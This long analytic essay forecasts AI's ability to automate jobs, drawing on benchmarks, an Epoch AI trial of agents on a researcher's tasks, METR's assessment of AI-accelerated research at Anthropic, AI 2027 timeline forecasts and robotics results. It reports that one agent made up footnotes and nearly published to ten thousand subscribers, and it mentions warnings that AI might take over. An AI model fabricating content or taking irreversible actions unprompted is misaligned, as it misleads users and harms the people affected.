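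Newer models have scored higher on GDPval. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, equalled or beat the professional in about 71% of comparisons, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better still. The 2.5% score on the Remote Labor Index came from agents that are now more than a year old, so it can't be used to estimate what agents can do today. It does show that a model could match experts on half the tasks in a well-made test of office work and still fail almost all freelance projects.

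### A rising tide and its projection to 2030

Mertens and colleagues found that success on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If progress continues at that pace, they project success rates by 2030 of

- 88% to 97% at minimally sufficient quality;
- 85% to 96% at the quality of an average worker;
- 78% to 91% at better than average quality.

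They treat these as an upper bound, because growth in compute or progress in algorithms could slow. The ranges depend on the length of the task.

They call this pattern a "rising tide", in contrast to "crashing waves", in which AI goes from nearly always failing at a type of task to nearly always succeeding. The curve's slope, b, is around 0.6 for each doubling of task length in METR's data, but about 0.08 in theirs. A curve that flat makes the idea of a time horizon almost meaningless. Their fitted equation for all 41 models puts the 50% horizon at about 100 hours and, if the line is extended that far, the 80% horizon at under three seconds.

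The flat curve also changes what a doubling time means. Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend. But because the curve is flat, more than four doublings a year raise the success rate by only 8 to 10 percentage points. Similar doubling times can therefore imply very different futures for workers. Under METR's curve, jobs of a given length become automatable within a year or two of each other, whereas under the flatter one AI can do a few more of every worker's tasks each year.

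It is unclear which curve applies to employment. OpenAI's October figures imply a b of about 0.46, close to METR's, although the tasks come from real research. Perhaps the curve is steeper for technical work, where one undetected mistake can ruin everything that follows, and perhaps a five-page memo is not much harder to write than a one-page memo.

### An attempt to automate one researcher's job

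Even realistic tests present tasks one at a time, ready to start. In February 2026 a writer at Epoch AI tried a more direct method. He gave agents three pieces of work that he and his colleagues had already done, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and asked whether he would use the result.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, quickly produced a site that worked and looked good. But the site's predictions differed widely from the real model's, and it lacked a mode for comparing scenarios.

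For the second, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article from data the writer supplied. The first draft had no graphs and contained unsupported claims. He gave it about forty editorial comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and he decided it would be quicker to start again himself.

The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch AI's website, a dull job that takes him about two hours. Claude struggled even to copy and paste. OpenAI's agent ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

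| Task | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

These are the writer's own forecasts, based on one attempt at each task by agents that developers have since replaced. His experiment is better evidence of how agents fail than of when they will succeed. The agents' failures came from not knowing what he wanted and not noticing when their own work had gone wrong, rather than from any of the three tasks being too difficult in the ordinary sense.

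He doesn't expect to lose his job in 2029, even if agents can do all three tasks by then. If Claude could write better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, for example, the staff would spend their time following up on the guests' answers. Part of a job is handling whatever machines can't yet do, so a list of today's tasks leaves out the work that will matter once those tasks are automated. He expects large parts of his present work to be automated by 2029 and the job itself to last "a handful more years", which would still end it long before 2050.

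### What present methods may lack

Some researchers think more progress of this kind won't produce AI that can replace a worker, because present methods lack something essential. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in a September 2026 interview with the French magazine Alliancy. This claim is too general to test directly, but he and other sceptics have named specific abilities they think are missing.

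**Learning on the job.** Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One of his reasons was that users can't tell an agent something and expect it to remember. A model's internal numbers normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it learns about an employer has to go into notes or into the text it receives with each request. The small corrections a new employee receives over months don't fit easily into either.

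Developers have given agents longer inputs and various kinds of memory, which help. But METR, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index all test an agent as if it were new to the work, so they don't measure whether it would do better in its sixth month than in its first. The forty comments at Epoch AI are a small piece of evidence that it might not, at least with the agents of early 2026. Karpathy's objection still applies for now, and agents could score 100% on all tests of this kind without overcoming it.

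**Learning from few examples.** People need far fewer examples than AI systems do. LeCun often cites a teenager who learns to drive in about twenty hours. François Chollet, who designed the programming library Keras, built a series of tests on a similar idea. He defines intelligence as how efficiently someone acquires new skills, so a high score gained through massive practice shows little intelligence.

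In Chollet's ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, leading models scored a few per cent at most. By December the best verified score was above 50%.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People could solve every game, while the best model at launch scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

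On the same day the foundation also published a score of 99.9% for the same model, Astra, with a different harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, carries out its moves and manages the record of what it has tried. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The higher one came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed for managing that record.

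The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models, and the foundation treats it that way. The higher figure may be more relevant to whether AI can replace workers, since an employer would buy the whole system and wouldn't care which part handled memory. The 37-point gap also suggests that much of what looked like weak reasoning was poor record-keeping, which engineers can fix without a new theory of intelligence.

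AI systems now seem able to work out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples. They still need far more data than people do to acquire their abilities, but this matters less for automation than it seems to, because a company pays for that training once and can then run many copies of the system.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks do badly on cases unlike those in their training. In May 2025, he raised a related objection to METR's tests in *The latest AI scaling graph*. He praised the care that went into the tasks but said that rating their difficulty by how long people take was a flawed premise. The GPT-5 results support him to some extent. Among tasks that take people similar amounts of time, the model always succeeded at a third and always failed at another third, which suggests that human time misses some of what makes a task hard for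 AI.

Marcus also ridiculed a forecast that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour. He seems to have been right that twelve months was too soon. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. But they had doubled that rate by October, so this example may not support his case for much longer.

The ARC results also count against the strongest version of this objection, since Chollet's puzzles and games are supposed to be new to whoever attempts them. But the games are small, closed environments that respond immediately to every move, and developers could prepare for that type of game after March. Someone handling an unusual customer complaint or a contract that doesn't fit any template gets no such immediate feedback. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks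 that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, the Substack footnotes were a better and cheaper test than ARC-AGI-3.

The oldest argument about the reliability of AI agents, which LeCun among others has made, is that errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes n dependent steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a hundred steps only 37% of the time.

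The arithmetic is right, but it depends on agents never noticing a mistake and going back to fix it. If errors simply compounded, an agent that succeeded at 90% of tasks would succeed at only 35% of tasks with ten times as many steps. Mertens and colleagues found a drop of less than seven points for tasks ten times as long. Task horizons have also grown from minutes to days, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long tasks are out of reach in principle.

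Karpathy makes a more modest point, which has held up much better. From his years on self-driving cars at Tesla, he describes progress as a "march of nines", in which getting from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as getting to 90% did, and 99.9% takes as much again. Mertens and colleagues' data fit this rather well. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Starting from 30% in the third quarter of 2025, that gives

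- 99% success between 2036 and 2039;
- 99.9% success between 2043 and 2048.

The trend may not last that long, and human workers also hand in work that a manager would send back. A 95% success rate would be enough for many office tasks, particularly if a second system checked the results. But for a job in which one failure in a thousand is too many, the trend would reach the required reliability only shortly before 2050, even though progress looks fast in 2030.

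OpenAI's figures are a similar reason for caution. On curves fitted to the March and October results, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to about 130, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. At that rate, the 80% horizon would take another twenty years to reach a working year, compared with less than three for METR's tasks at 50%. Two pairs of points are too few to support a forecast, especially since researchers probably gave the agents harder work once they had improved. But in Naam's fuller analysis, the 80% horizon at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

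METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as its published ones. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If b is 0.6, an agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. Someone who has to check an agent's work that often is still doing a large part of the job.

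## AI that speeds up AI research

A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over twenty orders of magnitude of effective compute gives human-level AI a 53% chance by 2050 if algorithms improve slowly after 2030. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as they do now, the two decades after 2030 would add about 12.5 orders of magnitude instead of 5.2, and her estimate would rise to 89%. Human researchers may not maintain that pace once their companies stop buying so many more chips each year. AI systems that do the research themselves might maintain it or go much faster.

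I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one. Most forecasters who expect human-level AI in the 2020s rely on the loop, while many who give dates decades later think it will be weak. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, notes that in some economic models automated research compresses many years of progress into months. The loop could run without robots because AI research happens on computers, but by itself it applies to cognitive tasks, not physical ones.

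### Returns to research

Software efficiency is how much AI performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further doubling takes more work. Economists summarise this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

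Suppose that AI does all the research and nobody adds any chips. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, but it also multiplies the work needed for the next doubling by 2^(1/r). Therefore

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) / 2.

When r is 1, the two effects cancel and progress stays steady. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and when it is below 1, each takes longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

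| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 256 years | 511 years |

With r at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall as software approaches its limits, though a loop could still improve software a great deal before then.

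### What AI workers cannot supply

An AI workforce can write code and think of ideas, but it can't produce computing power. Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it, which ties up chips. If research effort depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, doubling the labour alone raises effort by a factor of only 1.4. The loop then speeds up only if r is above 2. With r at 1.2, ten doublings take 17 years instead of three. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, extra workers add nothing once the chips are busy.

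Chips will probably keep improving, though, and this matters a good deal for 2050. If computing power doubles c times a year and labour has a share a in research effort, software efficiency settles at

r × c / (1 − a × r)

doublings a year, as long as a × r is below 1. Take chips that improve 1.4-fold a year, so that c is about 0.49, and an r of 0.8. If labour is all that matters, software improves 3.8-fold a year, which is faster than today. If experiments account for half of research effort, it improves 1.6-fold a year. Discussions of r tend to concentrate on whether it exceeds 1, because that decides whether progress explodes within a few years. Over a quarter of a century, a loop that never explodes could still do much of the work.

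### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast a type of software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, both then at Epoch AI, estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good public records, and about 1.4 for computer vision. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 for AI research as a whole, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range includes both a loop that stalls almost at once and one that finishes in a couple of years.

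The range of estimates for r is so wide mainly because nobody knows what to count as research effort. Algorithms have recently improved about threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings. If progress depends on the size of a company's research staff, and that doubles every year, r is 1.6. If progress depends instead on the computing power available for experiments, and that grows fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings, r is 1.6 divided by 2.3, or 0.7. The same rate of progress can therefore imply an r well above or well below 1.

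In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to try to measure how well labour can replace computing power in research. They found that labour replaced it easily when they counted all the computing power a company had for research, but hardly at all when they allowed for the rising cost of experiments close to the size of the best models. Which calculation applies depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models, and AI companies know much more about that than outsiders do.

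Those who expect a fast feedback loop reasonably argue that an AI with excellent "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, could make rapid progress even if the computing power for experiments stayed fixed. Researchers differ in this ability, and those with better taste learn more from the same chips. But taste is a kind of judgement, an area where AI has lagged.

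### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

The best-known forecasts built on the loop come from the AI Futures Project, a small organisation led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding at the leading company in March 2027, surpasses the best human AI researchers that summer, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Its writers thought this was one of the most likely outcomes, though their median dates were somewhat later.

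At the end of December 2025 the group replaced its model with one that gave later dates. The dates moved mainly because the group now expected AI to help less in the years before it could do all the coding. The new model's first milestone is the "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo put this at late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland at early 2032.

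The forecast dates then moved back towards the present. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons, including new measurements from METR. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
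|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone in the last row, a superhuman AI researcher, is harder to reach than the others. It is met when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human team working without AI.

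In August the group also introduced a simpler method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to the one based on time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the method extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

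The date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting value. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which it thought was too low because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a trial where they might have to work without it. Starting from 1.04 moves the date only to the spring of 2030. If the excess took a year to double, the date would be late 2030 even with Kokotajlo's starting value. He based his five-month doubling time partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift.

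The group also estimated in April that events were moving at roughly 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, and in August that they were moving at 70% to 90%. The scenario's coding milestone came 23 months after publication, so the April estimate implies that it will arrive in March 2028, and the August estimate implies some time between late May and December 2027. These estimates cover the early and easier part of the scenario. Most of the dramatic events in *AI 2027* come after AI has taken over research, and a steady pace before then can't show whether they will happen at all.

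### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November forecast followed a report by METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

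Their main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only statistical error. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a small news blog, other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

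METR's report gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Outsiders can't repeat the main calculation, because much of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

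METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present speed-up, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Attributing the speed-up to AI is the weakest step in the argument, because ruling out compute leaves many explanations besides AI labour. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models on three measures of capability, though a fourth measure showed no acceleration. That change came with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, at a time when AI did little research. Evidently, a company can double its speed of progress when its people find a better method.

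The direct evidence that AI is responsible comes largely from employees. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

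METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In a trial it published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved much since then, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which it speeds developers up. But people who misjudged whether AI was helping them at all may also misjudge whether it helps them threefold or twelvefold.

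Anthropic's other measures have similar problems. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models made the ratings behind this estimate. A straight line through the two percentages reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve is above 90% by February 2027. Todd extrapolated the same data and expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

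### What Anthropic withheld

METR submitted a report of about a hundred pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it hard to say how much AI is speeding up the research.

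That reason seems sincere, but it is also convenient. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like rapid progress. But its own safety policy attaches consequences to a large acceleration, which gives it a reason to report a smaller one.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research greatly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

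In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at a factor of 1.5 or more, and its later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than Haiku's because it includes newer, unreleased models. All of these figures are below 2, so they are consistent with a denial that progress had doubled. But few readers of August's public report would have guessed 1.97.

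The difference matters for safety rules as well as for forecasts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who produced the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, thinks Anthropic's policy implies that the company has also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

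### From twice as fast to 1.7

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's estimates to calculate how much AI itself speeds up progress. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, then AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Other inputs give quite different results.

| Total acceleration | If AI causes 80% of it | If AI causes half of it |
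|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's index) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 2.6 | 2 |

Speeding up all progress 1.7-fold requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in researchers' productivity. Effective compute normally grows about 15-fold a year, and progress 1.7 times as fast means 100-fold growth. If training compute still grows its usual fivefold, algorithms must contribute a factor of 20 instead of 3, which means improving 2.7 times as fast as usual. Researchers' productivity would have to rise even more, because research has diminishing returns and their supply of chips for experiments has not grown to match.

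The 1.7 figure would require algorithms at one company to improve nearly three times as fast as usual, mostly with AI as an assistant. That is alarming if it is right, but it needs strong evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's. However, METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration, which makes its conclusion somewhat more credible than if it had predicted one.

### The forecast of 10 November

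Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI would be better than the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, a higher standard of quality than LEAP's 90th-percentile professional. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down. In September, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, so forecasts that allow for a slowdown should have later dates.

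The group reached 2027 by several routes.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their earlier model, keeping only the runs in which AI speeds progress up 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's levels of automation | Late 2027 |
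| A simple model by Davidson, if the loop explodes | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them depend on about a year of data from one company, Anthropic. If something other than AI labour caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, most of the dates in the table would be too early.

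Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding progress up 1.7-fold by November. When a measurement lands where a model put 4% of its probability, the model may be wrong, or the measurement may be. Suppose METR would arrive at so high a figure half the time if it were true, and one time in twenty if it were not. The chance that it is true then rises from 4% to only 29%. If METR would make that mistake just one time in a hundred, the chance rises to 68%. By keeping only the runs that match 1.7, the filtered model takes the figure as settled. (The group's final forecasts also draw on other evidence, and its members may have had good reasons to trust METR over their own model.)

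In the typical remaining run, AI in September 2026 already has the research taste of a median human researcher. Yet when METR asked models that autumn to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the tests useful. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better at this. If they are not, either AI has sped up research without having much taste, or it has sped up research less than METR thinks.

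Over 19 months the group went from a scenario set in 2027 to medians of 2029 and 2032, and then back to 2027. They revised their dates in both directions and explained why each time, which is better than always predicting "next year". The changes are also small compared with the uncertainty they reported. In August, Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030, but his 10% and 90% dates were June 2027 and October 2070, a spread of 43 years. His median for a superhuman researcher moved by about three years, from around 2030 to 2027.

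In December the dates moved later largely because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can take over the research. In November they moved earlier because METR's estimate of the same speedup was high. It is worrying that one number nobody can measure well can move the forecast by years. The forecast relies on a feedback loop that magnifies any change in this number, so it will keep shifting until the evidence about the number improves.

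### Replies to the November forecast

In the most detailed reply, the blogger thezvi says he thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a little less likely than not. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks the people who changed their minds in November were late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing such an acceleration in AI research for months. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That range still fits the low end of METR's estimate.

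Paul Christiano went further than the AI Futures Project. According to thezvi, he said in three days of talks in November that very rapid progress was coming very soon and that AI might take over within six to twelve months. He wants developers to pause until they have better methods of alignment and security. Christiano knows the field extremely well, but his forecast is not entirely independent evidence, because he was responding to the same report and METR began as a team inside an organisation he founded.

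Naam's analysis of OpenAI's internal tasks, however, suggests that reliable performance on real research has grown much more slowly than METR's tests imply. The analysis covers a different company and predates METR's report on Anthropic, so it doesn't refute that report, but it does support one of METR's own caveats. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration may be confined to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. If so, Anthropic could keep doubling its pace on the index while people still did the harder parts of research, such as deciding what to study.

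METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Twelve months without a bottleneck would be enough for the November forecast, but it would be little evidence about r over the ten or more doublings that a full explosion would need.

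An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, offers a rival explanation for the faster pace, attributing the rapid growth in time horizons to reinforcement learning. While reinforcement learning took up a small part of a company's computing budget, the company could scale it up many times over at little cost. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget, so the essay predicted that the pace would ease in 2026 or 2027, though it still gave AGI a median of about three years. If AI labour is the main cause, Anthropic's progress should instead keep getting faster through 2027, even with no further shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning.

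## Physical work and robots

The feedback loop in AI research can run entirely on computers, but most jobs can't. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. The other 63% need somebody in person to lift, drive, cook, repair or serve, and the share is larger in poorer countries. Even if AI could do every remote job by 2030, full automation would still depend on machines that can move around and handle objects.

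### Moravec's paradox

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) observed that computers had done worst at what people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) gave an example from his own university, Carnegie Mellon, which had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level as long as somebody typed in the moves. But the best robot anyone could build to find and move ordinary chess pieces was complicated and unreliable.

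His explanation was that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have evolved to be very efficient at both. Picking up a cup seems easy only because everyone can do it. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people aren't especially good at it, though they had nothing to compare themselves with until computers arrived.

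Moravec also thought that the computers of 1978 were 100,000 to a million times too slow for these natural skills. If speed were the whole explanation, the paradox should have disappeared by now, but only about half of it has. Computers can recognise speech, describe a photograph and answer most common-sense questions, but they are still bad at controlling robot hands.

The most likely reason is a lack of training data. The internet supplied huge quantities of text, speech and pictures, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard each finger presses when a person ties a shoelace. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) trained its model on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement. The largest disclosed text datasets contain 40 trillion tokens, which would take a person about two billion hours to read at an ordinary speed, or 20,000 times as long. The comparison is rough, because an hour of movement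 holds more raw information than an hour of reading. On the other hand, 100,000 hours is about 17 years of waking life, and most 17-year-olds can do household chores such as loading a dishwasher. The shortage is therefore a problem for present training methods, but it doesn't rule out better methods that need less data.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, worked out what the paradox would mean for jobs. He had language models score 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four features, including how much digital data exists and how much people differ in ability. Large differences in ability suggest that a skill evolved late. Management and science scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. This ranking isn't independent evidence for the paradox, because Schaal built the paradox into the scores.

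Moravec's timetable has held up less well than his observation. In 1978 he thought human equivalence might be possible within about a decade. By 1991 he expected robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010, and machines that could replace people "in every essential task" from 2050. He also listed neural nets among the fads of the 1980s, but today's most capable robots use them.

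### What robots could do in 2026

Most attempts at a general-purpose robot now use a vision-language-action model. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, often steered by a person. Each recording pairs camera images and an instruction with the movements that followed, and the model learns to produce such movements. Engineers generally have to add demonstrations for each new task.

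In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tested four publicly available models on a simple warehouse job, moving wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. He works for a robotics company, Positronic Robotics, but other developers made the models. None could do the job until he had trained it on about 13 hours of demonstrations. After that training, the two best took about seven times as long per item as a person steering the same arm by remote control, with each outright failure counted as four minutes.

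The remote operators and the models used the same arm and gripper, so the gap between them comes from the software. A person working by hand would be faster still. The remote operators averaged 10.5 seconds an item, while Arkhangelskiy based his time limits on a human pace of about 2.7 seconds, presumably by hand. But he trained each model with its default recipe, and the model's developers could probably have made it perform better.

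Developers report much better results for their own models, as in *DAM-VLA* and *Beyond Data Scaling*. *VLA-REPLICA*, by contrast, is a benchmark, and the models it tests include ACT, one of those Arkhangelskiy tested.

| Test on real robots | Model | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAM-VLA* (2026), picking and placing | The developers' own | 91.4% | 82.2% |
| *DAM-VLA*, picking and placing | CogACT, a rival | 65.7% | 60.0% |
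| *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) | The developers' own | 92.5% on short tasks | 82.5% on long tasks, with credit for each step |
| *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), tabletop tasks | ACT | 18% | 8% |

On comparable tasks, the models score six to ten percentage points lower in unfamiliar conditions, a much smaller gap than the one between different tests. These conditions involve new objects or backgrounds for a task the robot has practised, not a new job. Small changes can also have large effects. When Arkhangelskiy moved the camera and bins to the opposite side, one model's completion rate changed by 22 points.

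Most of these percentages are very uncertain. Arkhangelskiy looked at 13 recent papers on such models and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, without confidence intervals. A robot that succeeds in 15 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Success rates also depend on the choice of robot. In *LM-X* (2026), the developers' new model succeeded 73.5% of the time on robots that were rare or absent in its early training. On the same robots, the two models that did best in *PhAIL* succeeded less often, with 50.7% for Nvidia's GR00T (a slightly newer version than in *PhAIL*) and 36.4% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

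Household tasks are harder for robots than bin picking. Xiaomi's model succeeded 57.4% of the time on RoboCasa365, a set of household tasks in simulated kitchens, which was 10.8 percentage points better than any earlier method.

General AI models can also steer a robot directly, but slowly. In *Roboclock* (2026), six models controlled a real robot arm. On two tasks that take a person two or three seconds, the models had four times as long, but every attempt they completed was late. On average, the best two models got roughly twice as far through the tasks as GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

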